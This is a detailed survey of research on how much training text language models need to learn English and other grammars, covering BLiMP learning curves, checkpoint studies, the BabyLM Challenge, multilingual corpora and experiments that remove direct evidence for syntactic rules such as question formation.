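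A projection in the BLiMP paper shows how far off such estimates can be. Warstadt and colleagues retrained an LSTM and Transformer-XL, an early transformer, on ten corpora from 125,000 to 64 million tokens. Each time the corpus doubled, the LSTM gained about 6 percentage points on the agreement of reflexive pronouns and 4 on determiner–noun agreement, but only 0.8 on negative polarity items and 0.4 on islands. At those rates, reaching human level on the hardest phenomena would take well over 10^20 tokens. Yet GPT-2 scored 70.6% on islands after roughly 8 billion tokens, and RoBERTa-base scored 80.7% after about 30 billion words, only 4 points below individual people. The comparison is loose because these are different models trained on different text. But Warstadt and colleagues suspected that the true curve was S-shaped, and a straight line fitted to the flat start of such a curve underestimates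 later progress. A plateau between 10 and 80 million words may likewise come before a later rise.

### Architecture against the amount of text

Most of these comparisons change the model's design along with the amount of text. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020, *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*) separated the two by training five kinds of model on the same newspaper text, in nested corpora of 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens. The models were an LSTM, GPT-2, an LSTM variant built to favour nested structure, a network that learns to produce each sentence together with its parse tree, and a baseline 5-gram model.

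Their tests are stricter than BLiMP's. One uses the sentence *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*, which trips readers up at *found* because they have taken *kicked* for the main verb. A model passes an item only if three conditions hold:

- *Found* is less surprising (more probable) when *forgotten*, which can't be mistaken for a main verb, replaces *kicked*.
- It is also less surprising when the sentence begins *The child who was kicked*.
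- Swapping the verbs matters less once *who was* is there.

There are 34 such sets of items, and random guessing passes only about a quarter of them overall.

Scores varied more with the kind of model than with the size of the corpus. In a regression that used both to predict scores, each had a significant effect, but leaving out the kind of model worsened the fit more than leaving out corpus size. Corpus size clearly mattered only on the agreement tests, where models trained on a million tokens did poorly. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that agreement improves mostly between 1 and 10 million words.

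GPT-2 trained on 14 or 42 million tokens scored about as well as the released GPT-2, which was trained on over 100 times as much text. This supports the 10-to-100-million figure less strongly than it appears to, because Hu and colleagues reused the released model's vocabulary of word pieces, which OpenAI had derived from its much larger corpus. When they retrained GPT-2 on whole words, its grammar scores dropped sharply, so part of the small models' success came from text outside their own corpus. The wider finding about model design still held when Hu and colleagues left GPT-2 out of the analysis.

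The network that learned parse trees matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as many tokens, but the trees came from an existing parser. Neither result shows what a model can learn from 14 million tokens of raw text alone.

Warstadt and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from BLiMP, that the amount of training text mattered most. Their LSTM and Transformer-XL, each trained on roughly 100 million tokens, scored almost the same (69.8% and 69.6%), and both scored lower than GPT-2, which was trained on 8 billion. Hu and colleagues compared only corpora of fewer than 50 million tokens, so model design could matter more at that scale, and the amount of text could matter more between 100 million and 8 billion.

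### Uneven gains and their cost

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues ran Hu and colleagues' tests on the twelve MiniBERTas that Zhang and colleagues used for their curves. Because these are masked models, the researchers had to hide everything to the right of each word being scored. The models still had access to the sentence's length, so their scores are not comparable with those of causal models.

The million-word models clearly scored worst on average, but above that size more text did not reliably help. The billion-word models scored highest in three of the six groups of tests. In a fourth group, which tests whether a model predicts a second clause after an opening such as *Because the students did not like the material*, the 10- and 100-million-word models scored clearly higher than the billion-word models. Two models trained on the same 100 million words differed by 15 points, and the better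 one outscored all three billion-word models.

Scores on the structural probes rose more smoothly with corpus size. The share of sentences in which the probe found the root of the parse tree was 57% at 1 million words, 69% at 10 million, 81% at 100 million and 84% at a billion. Even so, two of the billion-word models differed by 6.5 points in the share of connections between words that the probe recovered, more than the average gain from 100 million to a billion words.

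Their perplexities differed by only 0.09, so among models trained on corpora of the same size, how well a model predicts text is a poor guide to its syntax. Hu and colleagues found the same, and *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, describes it as the general pattern. The MiniBERTa runs kept for their low perplexity may therefore not have been the ones with the best grammar.

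Pérez-Mayos and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three tasks and estimated what each group of models had cost to develop. They took the price of training RoBERTa-base on rented processors, about $61,000, scaled it down by corpus size, and multiplied it by the number of training runs at each size.

| Pretraining text | Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy, %) | Dependency parsing (% of words attached and labelled correctly) | Paraphrase identification (F1) | Estimated cost |
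|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 91.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 | $50 |
| 10 million | 94.4 | 79.9 | 84.8 | $500 |
| 100 million | 95.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 | $5,075 |
| 1 billion | 96.0 | 85.7 | 89.6 | $20,320 |

Of the total improvement in parsing between 1 million and a billion words, 71% came by 10 million words and 91% by 100 million. The first step is probably exaggerated because the network used at 1 million words was smaller. The last tenfold increase in text raised parsing by less than 2 points. Paraphrase identification, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, improved more slowly, with 53% of the gain by 10 million words and 80% by 100 million. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction expected if understanding takes more text than grammar. The largest size had 10 runs, and giving it 25 like other sizes would have cost about $50,000.

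### Following one long training run

The other kind of study uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. A single run can supply dozens of points on a curve, while training separate models supplies only four or five. But a checkpoint at 100 million tokens differs from a model trained on a 100-million-token corpus until its predictions stop improving.

The converged model reads its corpus many times, whereas the checkpoint has normally read each token once. Renduchintala and Bhatia, for example, trained GPT-2 on 100 million tokens for 20 epochs, so it processed 2 billion. The checkpoint's parameters have also been updated far fewer times, because large runs process a lot of text per update. Pythia, a family of causal models trained on 300 billion tokens, used about 2 million tokens per update, so 100 million tokens amount to only about 50 updates. The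 learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, also follows a schedule designed for the whole run. It is usually still rising early on, but a converged model has finished with small steps that let its parameters settle. The checkpoint therefore shows what a model has learned after processing that much text, which can be much less than the text could have taught it.

Pythia models needed far more text than LSTMs to learn subject-verb agreement. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tested ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. After 512 updates, or roughly a billion tokens, they still preferred a singular verb whatever the subject. By update 2,000, or about 4 billion tokens, the median accuracy of the ten was 96.9%. Van Schijndel and colleagues' LSTMs reached 95.6% on simple agreement after training on 2 million words.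 The tests differ, but not by enough to explain such a large gap in training text.

The larger model's accuracy fell from 99.0% at that point to 94.8% at the end of training, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026).

In checkpoint studies, learning syntax "early" can still mean learning it after billions of tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, repeated RoBERTa's training on a 46-billion-token corpus and tested 62 checkpoints. On probes for linguistic features, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of the updates, or about 25 billion tokens processed. Most measures of factual and commonsense knowledge took more than half of the run to get as close to their best scores. Zhang and colleagues found the same order, but with far fewer tokens. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026)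 reports that Pythia starts to learn word endings by about 100 million tokens, and that this learning matures between 1 billion and 100 billion.

Checkpoints saved during training are better evidence about the order in which models learn grammar. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen et al., 2021) compared BLiMP scores across several small transformers trained on about 3 billion words. When two sizes of GPT-2 were matched for how well they predicted text, their accuracies on the 67 paradigms correlated above 0.9 throughout training. Changing the training text altered the order more than changing the random starting parameters did, but this effect shrank as training went on. Models seem to learn grammar in a similar order, with more text mostly taking them further through it.

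Further training does not always raise the BLiMP score. Choshen and colleagues found groups of paradigms on which accuracy stayed near chance, and others on which it fell almost to zero. One reason is that surface shortcuts solve part of BLiMP. A model that scores sentences only by how frequent their words are gets seven paradigms completely right and eight completely wrong. Early in training, a network resembles simple models like this one. When it later relies on wider context, its accuracy can fall on paradigms that a shortcut had solved.

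Bunzeck and Zarrieß give an example of such a shortcut. In one paradigm, the grammatical sentence always has a pronoun like *her* where the ungrammatical one has *herself*. *Her* is about 27 times as common in a large web corpus, so models score perfectly almost from the start. They also found pairs of paradigms within one phenomenon, especially for filler–gap dependencies, where the score on one rises as the score on the other falls, so an average over the phenomenon hides both changes.

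The largest Pythia models they tested made most of their gains in the first 12 to 15 billion tokens, or 4–5% of training, and levelled off at 82%. The smallest, with 14 million parameters, reached 65% after 300 billion tokens. One of their own models, with 11 million parameters, scored 71% after one pass through 100 million tokens. They suggest that their more varied training text may explain their model's higher score. Updating the model after every 16 passages may also have helped, because it gave the model many more updates per token.

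A model may still be learning grammar after its BLiMP accuracy levels off. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a plateau on BLiMP well before it rose above chance on rare constructions such as *let alone*. The tests of these constructions cover meaning as well as form.

### What the averages conceal

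Renduchintala and Bhatia compared models trained on the widest range of text sizes, from 100 million tokens to more than 15 trillion. The table gives their scores for all of BLiMP and for four of its paradigms, with an invented example pair for each paradigm. SmolLM2 is a small open model with 135 million parameters, close to GPT-2's 124 million.

| Test | Grammatical, then ungrammatical | GPT-2, 100 million tokens | GPT-2, 10 billion | SmolLM2, trillions | Llama 3 70B, over 15 trillion |
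|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | | 74.8 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 84.2 |
| *Ever* with *only* | Only the guests who Ann knows have ever sung. / The guests who only Ann knows have ever sung. | 20.9 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 63.8 |
| Reflexive after *it's* | It's herself that Ann admires. / It's herself that admires Ann. | 37.2 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 49.6 |
| Quantifier with *there* | Every guest was there singing. / There was every guest singing. | 23.4 | 23.2 | 33.5 | 57.6 |
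| Question out of a subject | Who did Ann's visiting Tim annoy? / Who did Ann's visiting annoy Tim? | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.4 | 49.9 |

Training on 100 million tokens closes 72% of the gap between chance and Llama 3 on the overall score, and training on 10 billion closes 88%, which agrees with the idea that most of the gain comes early. Extra text also helps little without a larger network, since SmolLM2 scores no higher than GPT-2 does after 10 billion tokens. The smaller GPT-2 run went through its corpus 20 times, so the two GPT-2 models differ less in how much text they processed than in how much they had available.

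The four paradigms do not follow this curve. Training GPT-2 on a hundred times more text nearly triples its score on *ever* with *only*, but leaves its scores on the reflexive and quantifier tests where they were. On the reflexive test, accuracy rose early in the 10-billion-token run and then declined. Even Llama 3 scores at chance on two of the four paradigms. Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently prefers the wrong sentence, so something in ordinary text must lead it to do so. In the quantifier test, the cause may be that *There was* is a much more common way to begin a sentence than *Every guest was there*. Renduchintala and Bhatia then added examples to the corpus to test whether a shortage of them caused the low scores.

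The GPT-2 trained on 100 million tokens scored above 90% on 19 of the 67 paradigms and below 50% on nine. Some of its high scores are less impressive than they look, because the model scored low on the opposite case. BLiMP tests filler–gap dependencies partly by contrasting *that* with question words. In *Ann knew that Tim fixed the car*, nothing is missing after the verb, so *that* is right and *what* is wrong. In *Ann knew what Tim fixed*, the object is missing, so *what* is right and *that* is wrong. When a relative clause separates the two ends of the dependency, the model gets 97.5% of the first kind right and 23.8% of the second. The 60.7% average may reflect a preference for *that* more than a half-learned rule, since a model that always preferred *that* and knew nothing about gaps would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

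## The BabyLM Challenge: how well models do on 10 and 100 million words

The learning curves so far come from a handful of standard model designs, so a low score could mean that the corpus was too small or that the design made poor use of it. The BabyLM Challenge helps to separate these explanations by fixing the number of words and the tests and leaving nearly everything else to the competing teams. The best score in a round is therefore a lower bound on how well a model can do with that much text. A poor score is only weak evidence that the corpus was too small, because another method might do better with the same words.

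The first round, in 2023, received 162 models. According to Wilcox and colleagues, its word limit covered all the software a team used. That would rule out a vocabulary derived from a larger corpus, like the one Hu and colleagues gave their small GPT-2 models.

### The rules and the corpus

| Round | Tracks | Limit on repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Strict (100 million words), Strict-Small (10 million), Loose (100 million, plus data such as audio or code) | None |
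| 2024 | Strict, Strict-Small, Multimodal (text and images) | None |
| 2025 | Strict, Strict-Small, Multimodal, Interaction (feedback from a larger model) | 100 million words processed in Strict-Small, 1 billion elsewhere |
| 2026 | Strict, Strict-Small, Multilingual (English, Dutch and Chinese) | As in 2025 |

Without a limit on passes, a model can process far more words than the corpus contains. ELC-BERT, which won both Strict and Strict-Small in 2023, went through the 10-million-word corpus more than 2,000 times, so it processed over 20 billion words. In 2024, entries that trained for more epochs did better. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) justifies the limit on the grounds that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and that unlimited training favours groups with more computing power.

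The organisers supply a corpus for each track. The 2025 version of the 100-million-word corpus had these sources:

| Source | Kind of text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Speech to children | 29 million |
| Project Gutenberg | Children's stories | 26 million |
| OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 20 million |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles in plain English | 15 million |
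| British National Corpus | Conversation | 8 million |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 1 million |

About 70% of this text is meant for children or written in simple English, up from 39% in the first round, though that share doesn't measure how closely the text resembles what a child hears. For 2026 the organisers also filtered out toxic passages, because models trained on the earlier corpus had produced hate speech and an analysis had found that corpus more toxic than the text used to train BERT (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

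Teams may also replace the official text with their own, which complicates the lower bound. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, took a third of its words from the BabyLM corpus, a third from web pages selected for educational value, and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a larger language model. The 2026 rules go further and let a larger model write training text or give feedback in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks. The words it writes count towards the limit, but the text it learned from does not. A score reached this way is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from 100 million words of ordinary language, because the words were carefully chosen and some were written by a model trained on far more text.

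### Scores on BLiMP

The table gives BLiMP accuracy in percent. The 2023 figures come from Wilcox and colleagues, and those for GPT-BERT and GPT-2 come from Bazin and colleagues.

| Model | Round | Kind | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M (best baseline) | 2023 | Causal | 63 | 75 |
| McGill-BERT | 2023 | Masked | 75 | 84 |
| ELC-BERT | 2023 | Masked | 80 | 85 |
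| GPT-BERT | 2024 | Both | 81 | 86 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 2025 | Causal | – | 75 |

For comparison, RoBERTa-base scored 87% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 84% when tested with the 2023 organisers' software. Zhang and colleagues had measured RoBERTa-base at 85.4%, so a difference of a point or two between studies means little.

The choice of method mattered at least as much as the amount of text. At 10 million words ELC-BERT beat the baseline by 17 points, while training the baseline on ten times as much text raised its score by 12. ELC-BERT's 80% is also well above the 72% that Zhang and colleagues' models averaged at that size, and slightly above their 78% at 100 million words. Their curve therefore understated how much grammar a model can learn from 10 million words, at least if it rereads them thousands of times, as ELC-BERT did. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained ELC-BERT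 for 20 passes, its scores dropped only slightly, to about the level of the other leading entries.

The winner of the Loose track, Contextualizer, cut the 100-million-word corpus into chunks and recombined each with others 40 times, which gave it as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words. The model scored 86% on BLiMP.

Charpentier and colleagues report that by 2025 some entries in the Strict and Interaction tracks did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but worse on understanding tasks. The BLiMP result is less impressive than it sounds, because very large models do not score much above the mid-eighties, so the average barely separates a good small model from one trained on trillions of words. The small models that match Llama are also mostly masked models, which have an advantage on these tests over causal models like Llama. Both the small and the large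 models score well below the 96.4% that a majority vote of people reaches.

Wilcox and colleagues checked whether the 2023 entries did worse on the constructions that figure in the poverty of the stimulus debate, such as island effects and filler–gap dependencies, than on the other tests. The average scores on the two groups were almost the same. This is more encouraging for small models than Zhang and colleagues' results, where island effects lagged well behind agreement. But the comparison pools strong and weak entries, and BLiMP's sentences are not always the ones linguists argue about. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words gets only 65% on a benchmark built around the disputed constructions.

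The 2023 organisers kept a supplement to BLiMP hidden until two weeks before the deadline. It tests, among other things, whether an answer fits its question. ELC-BERT scored 67% on the supplement when trained on 10 million words and 77% when trained on 100 million. This gain of 10 points, compared with 5 on BLiMP itself, suggests that models need more text to learn the rules of conversation than to learn sentence grammar.

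### The 2026 leaderboard

The fourth round's workshop was scheduled for late October 2026 in Budapest, at the language-technology conference EMNLP. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who entered the round, reproduce the Strict-Small leaderboard from 8 September in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. The ten entries listed score between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, well below the 80% and 81% of the earlier winners. In the Strict track, the best English score on 6 May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), compared with 86% for GPT-BERT.

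This does not mean that teams have become worse at teaching grammar, because the earlier winners faced no cap on passes through the training text and the scoring has changed. BLiMP and its supplement made up half of the total score in 2023, whereas in 2026 BLiMP is one of nine equally weighted measures. The others include tracking objects as they move between containers and predicting how long people take to read a word. A team can now rise in the ranking by giving up a few points on BLiMP for larger gains on other measures. For both reasons, the 2026 scores are a looser lower bound on how much grammar a model can learn than the scores from the first two rounds.

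The top entry in that snapshot scored 42.25 out of 100 overall. It came from an AI system at Zhejiang University that searched the literature, designed the training methods and ran the experiments itself.

### How GPT-BERT works

GPT-BERT, which is trained by both the causal and the masked method, has the best BLiMP scores at both sizes. In the training sentence *the keys to the cabinet are rusty*, a causal model reads up to *cabinet*, the fifth word, and predicts the sixth word at that fifth position. An ordinary masked model reads the whole sentence with *are* blanked out and predicts the missing word at the sixth position, where the blank is.

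GPT-BERT moves the masked prediction one place to the left. When *are* is blanked out, the model still sees *rusty*, but it predicts the missing word at the position of *cabinet*, as a causal model would. Masked and causal training then have the same target at the same position and differ only in which words the network sees, so one network can do both without extra parameters.

Training mixes the two in a fixed proportion. The trained model can generate text from left to right, and it can also score a sentence using the context on both sides of each word.

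For the 2025 round, the organisers trained GPT-BERT with three different proportions and scored each version both ways. The figures are averages over all the language tasks, of which BLiMP is only one.

| Share of causal training | 10M words, both sides | 10M words, left only | 100M words, both sides | 100M words, left only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 56.7 | 56.1 | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| 50% | 57.3 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 60.1 |
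| 6% | 57.3 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-2 (all causal) | – | 49.1 | – | 55.4 |

Each version scores 0.6 to 5.2 points higher when it can use context on both sides, even though the trained network is the same. Part of the masked models' lead therefore comes from how they are tested. The proportion of causal training makes little difference when the model is tested with context on both sides.

GPT-BERT also beats GPT-2 by 2 to 7 points when it sees only the left context. The gap could come from the training method, attention mechanism, learning rate or batch size, since the two networks differ in all four. Masked training may also suit a small corpus that a model reads many times. It hides different words on each pass, so the model has new predictions to make, while a causal model makes the same predictions each time and can start to memorise the answers.

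A more even comparison of masked and causal models comes from a Chinese competition modelled on BabyLM. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several designs of about 14 million parameters, each trained by the organisers on the same 102 million words for 20 passes. The masked model averaged 57.7 on the grammar and understanding tasks and the causal transformer 55.9, so the lead shrinks to under two points when size, vocabulary and text are the same.

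### What the winners changed

The 2025 models that won on language tasks in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks both build on GPT-BERT and change how it hides text during training. The Strict-Small winner, AMLM, more often hides the tokens it still predicts poorly. The Strict winner is a diffusion model, which learns to restore passages with varying amounts of text missing. AMLM averaged 58.3 on the language tasks, against 57.3 for the GPT-BERT baseline. The diffusion model averaged 58.4 against the baseline's 63.0, so the 2024 design was still ahead at 100 million words.

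The most popular idea has been curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy text before hard text, somewhat as a child does. It brought only marginal gains in 2023, and Charpentier and colleagues again found that new training methods and model designs did better. Submissions that used the model to guide the choice of text, for example by selecting passages it was uncertain about, were more successful than those based on human ideas of difficulty.

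### What the checkpoints show

Since 2025 the rules have required teams to submit checkpoints, taken after every million words early in training and at wider intervals later. In all the models, accuracy on BLiMP rises with the number of words processed. Another test gives the model an invented verb such as *veed* and compares its probabilities for the past tenses *veeded*, *ved* and *vode* with the preferences of people who saw the same verb. But scores on this test do not change for the first 10 to 50 million words, and then start to climb.

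Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may be moving from memorised forms or an overextended rule to a real generalisation, but have not tested this. The word counts include repeated passes, so 50 million words for a Strict-Small model means five passes over the same 10 million. The late rise therefore need not depend on new text.

Models do not always learn in the same order as children. In a 2025 submission that Charpentier and colleagues summarise, Olivia La Fiandra and colleagues compared model checkpoints with recordings of children's speech. The children consistently produced *a* before *the*, while the models learned *the* first, probably because *the* is more frequent.

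### Other languages

Nearly all of this evidence is about English, which has little grammatical agreement and a fairly fixed word order. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), in *BabyBabelLM*, collected similar corpora for 45 languages, including speech to children, schoolbooks, children's books and subtitles. They measured size by the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content, so "100 million words" means the equivalent of 100 million English words. Nine languages have a corpus of that size, 15 have the equivalent of 10 million words, and 21 have the equivalent of 1 million.

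A GPT-2 with only 17 million parameters was trained on each language for ten passes over the data, then tested with MultiBLiMP, a set of minimal pairs for agreement in number, person and gender. The pairs come from collections of parsed sentences rather than being generated from templates.

| Corpus (English equivalent) | Examples of accuracy on MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|
| 100 million words | French 94%, Dutch 91%, German 89%, English 82%, Persian 71% |
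| 10 million words | Basque 95%, Greek 89%, Spanish 83%, Hebrew 70% |
| 1 million words | Danish 82%, Romanian 74%, Turkish 65%, Russian 59% |

Scores rise with the size of the corpus, as they do in English, but they differ as much between languages as between corpus sizes. The Basque model did better with 10 million words than the English one with 100 million. Basque verbs agree with more than their subject, so a Basque text may contain more evidence about agreement. The test items also differ between languages, so these comparisons are rough.

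English models learn agreement before other parts of grammar, and agreement tests also make these models look better at grammar than they are. On benchmarks that cover more of a language's grammar, the Chinese model scored 70% after training on 100 million words, and the Japanese one scored 62% after 10 million. On most tests of reasoning and knowledge, the models scored close to chance in every language.

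Jumelet and colleagues also trained bilingual models, each on English and one of the other languages with a large corpus. Each bilingual model trained on 200 million tokens for five passes instead of ten, so it processed about as much text as a monolingual model. Agreement scores hardly changed, so sharing a small network with English neither visibly helped nor hurt. A single model for all 45 languages, trained on about a billion tokens in a single pass, generally did worse than the separate models. It did better in only four languages, all with the smallest corpora.

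The 2026 Multilingual track is harder because models must learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a total of 100 million words, which teams may divide as they like. *Right Tool, Right Job* describes a French-only model, trained within the same word limit, that scored 86% on a set of minimal pairs for Quebec French. That is higher than any score on the 2026 leaderboard in May, but the tests differ, so it does not show that French is easier to learn.

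The Chinese challenge gives a better idea of how much method can improve results outside English. It ranked 18 entries and set no limit on passes over the training text. Those with results on ZhoBLiMP, which has 118 paradigms, scored between 53% and 82%. Jumelet and colleagues' small GPT-2 scored 70% on the same benchmark after training on about the same amount of text from the same collection. The best entry beat it by 12 points, much as ELC-BERT beat the baselines in English. Masked designs again made up most of the ranking, with 13 of the 18 places.

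Another track of the Chinese competition tested models on facts about written characters, such as which ones sound alike and what parts they are made of. Most entries scored near chance, because ordinary text seldom states such facts. The winning team scored 92% after adding sentences that stated these facts, which made up 6.8 million of its 93 million training words. Its model could identify characters that sound alike even when they had never appeared together in its training text, but it could identify a character's parts mainly when the added sentences had covered that character.

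## Experiments that remove or add particular sentences

A model trained on 100 million words may fail a grammar test because its corpus rarely contains the construction, or because the network can't learn the rule from the examples there. Comparing corpus sizes doesn't separate these causes, since a larger corpus contains more of everything. Several groups have therefore kept the amount of text fixed and changed which sentences it contains. Some remove the sentences that show a construction and test whether the model learns it anyway, while others add such sentences and test whether a model that failed now passes.

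### The poverty of the stimulus argument

Linguists care about the difference because of the poverty of the stimulus argument, which Yang and colleagues set out in five steps:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. The speech a child hears is finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, and it fits most of those rules equally well.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
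4. It is not obvious how a learner with only general-purpose methods could pick it out from the same speech.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that steer them towards it.

The classic case is the English yes-or-no question, in which *The dog is hungry* becomes *Is the dog hungry?* A child who hears only short questions like this could conclude either that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front or that the main clause's auxiliary does. The two rules give different results when the subject contains a relative clause. From *The dog that is barking is hungry*, the main-clause rule correctly produces *Is the dog that is barking hungry?* and the first-auxiliary rule produces *Is the dog that barking is hungry?* In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged about three to four and a half got such questions right 38% of the time, and older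 children, up to almost six, got them right 80% of the time.

Adults rarely correct children's grammar, so a child has to learn the rule for forming questions from the sentences people say. Questions with a relative clause in the subject are direct evidence, because they fit only the main-clause rule. Amy Perfors and colleagues argued in 2011 that a child may not need them, since much of the rest of English is easier to describe in terms of phrases than word order. In *The man who was here left. He saw the cat*, for example, *he* stands for the whole phrase *the man who was here*. A child who has learned from such indirect evidence that sentences consist of phrases might need little further evidence to learn the question rule.

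Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, describe an ideal test of the argument. It would train a powerful learner, with no bias towards the syntactic rule in question, on what a child hears, then check whether it learned the rule. No current network meets all three conditions, but Lan and colleagues think one can stand in for such a learner. If the network learns the rule from a child-sized corpus, the corpus probably held enough evidence. If it fails, the cause could be either the corpus or the network.

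### How rare the direct evidence is

Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that the decisive questions make up less than 0.1% of the sentences in speech to children. Yang and colleagues found 0.22% in their own 100-million-word corpus, which also includes subtitles, stories and encyclopedia articles. For binding, they counted sentences in which a reflexive, such as *herself*, comes after at least two nouns or pronouns, so that a learner can see which one it refers to. These made up 0.067% of the corpus's sentences. Both of their counts are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues preferred to remove some harmless sentences rather than miss an informative one.

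A 10-million-word corpus of this kind has about 1.4 million sentences, so at those rates it would contain roughly 3,000 of the questions and 1,000 of the reflexives. Whether a few thousand examples are enough to learn from depends on the learner, and experiments can answer this for networks.

### Removing the evidence for one rule

The most direct experiment removes the decisive questions from a model's training text. *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, a talk by Warstadt that covers work from his 2022 dissertation, describes 48 RoBERTa-type models, each trained from scratch. Warstadt trained half of them on text with these questions filtered out and half on unfiltered text. The corpora had 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of either written or spoken language, and he trained three models for each combination.

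From a billion words of books and Wikipedia, the filter removed 1.7% of the text, including 99% of the direct evidence. Direct evidence was 51% of what it removed, and therefore just under 0.9% of the original text. That is several times the rate that Yang and colleagues found, but their corpus was mostly simpler and more conversational, and they may have defined direct evidence differently.

Warstadt then tested the models on minimal pairs of questions written from eight templates. Filtering did not change the models' scores on any phenomenon in BLiMP, so it did no general damage. It lowered scores on the questions slightly, and only for models trained on written text. Only the best model learned the main-clause rule from indirect evidence alone, and Warstadt lists reproducing its success as an open problem.

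He also worries that the filter missed some direct evidence. If it missed 1%, and sentences average about 20 words, a filtered corpus of a billion words would still contain around 4,000 of the decisive questions. These could matter, because networks can sometimes learn from very few examples.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the same kind of filtering to a wide range of BLiMP constructions. Small transformers and LSTMs lost relatively little accuracy when the corpus contained no direct evidence for a construction. The transformers predicted text better, but the LSTMs generalised from indirect evidence just as well.

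### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench for the constructions at the centre of the poverty of the stimulus debate, with 500 minimal pairs for each of nine tests in four groups:

| Group | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
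| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

The last group tests a limit on contraction. *Who do you want to laugh?* is grammatical, but *want to* cannot become *wanna* in that question, because *who* is the subject of *laugh*. To check the pairs, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, which sentence in each was grammatical. It got more than 90% right on all nine tests.

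The training corpora have 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Transcribed speech, including film subtitles, makes up about three quarters of the three smaller ones and 38% of the largest. Each smaller corpus has two versions, one without the sentences that give direct evidence for question formation and binding, and one with such sentences put back at their natural rate. The largest has only an unfiltered version. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on each version, and also tested the released GPT-2. The table gives the transformers' accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

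| Group | 10M, removed | 10M, put back | 30M, removed | 30M, put back | 50M, removed | 50M, put back | 100M, unfiltered | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 61.5 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

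Yang and colleagues emphasise that with 10 million words and no direct evidence, the transformers are significantly above chance in all four groups. For question formation, this is weak evidence that they learned a rule. The transformers score between 52% and 56% at every corpus size, and their score tends to fall as the corpus grows. The 5-gram models score between 57% and 61% on the same test when trained on the filtered corpora, so a few points above chance can come from which words tend to occur together.

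Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. Where a model is near chance either way, as with question formation, this mostly shows that a few thousand examples were not enough for this network. Other learners might still benefit from such examples. On *wanna*, transformers scored 9 to 13 points higher when the direct evidence for the other constructions was removed. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing many ordinary questions makes the ones with *wanna* more prominent. But these scores have standard deviations of up to 14 points between training runs.

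The average binding score combines two very different results. After 100 million words, the transformers score 91.1% on pairs like the one in the table, where the reflexive must refer to something in its own clause. They score only 55.1% on pairs that test c-command, a condition that bars a reflexive from referring to a noun nested inside another phrase. In *The girl said that the boy who likes the woman hurt himself*, *woman* is closer to *himself* than *boy* is, but it is inside the relative clause. Half of the c-command templates have this structure, and in the other half the right noun is also the nearest one. A model that matched the reflexive to the nearest noun would therefore get about 50% on c-command and 100% on pairs like *The boy said the girl likes herself*. The transformers' scores are close to this pattern, as are GPT-2's, at 95.6% on the same-clause pairs and 59.4% on c-command.

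GPT-2, which was trained on far more text, does much better than the small models on islands and question formation. It scores below chance on *wanna*, probably because it was trained mostly on written text, where the form is rare. *Wanna* occurs in 0.011% of the sentences in the 100-million-word Wikipedia corpus, and models trained on that corpus also do poorly on the test.

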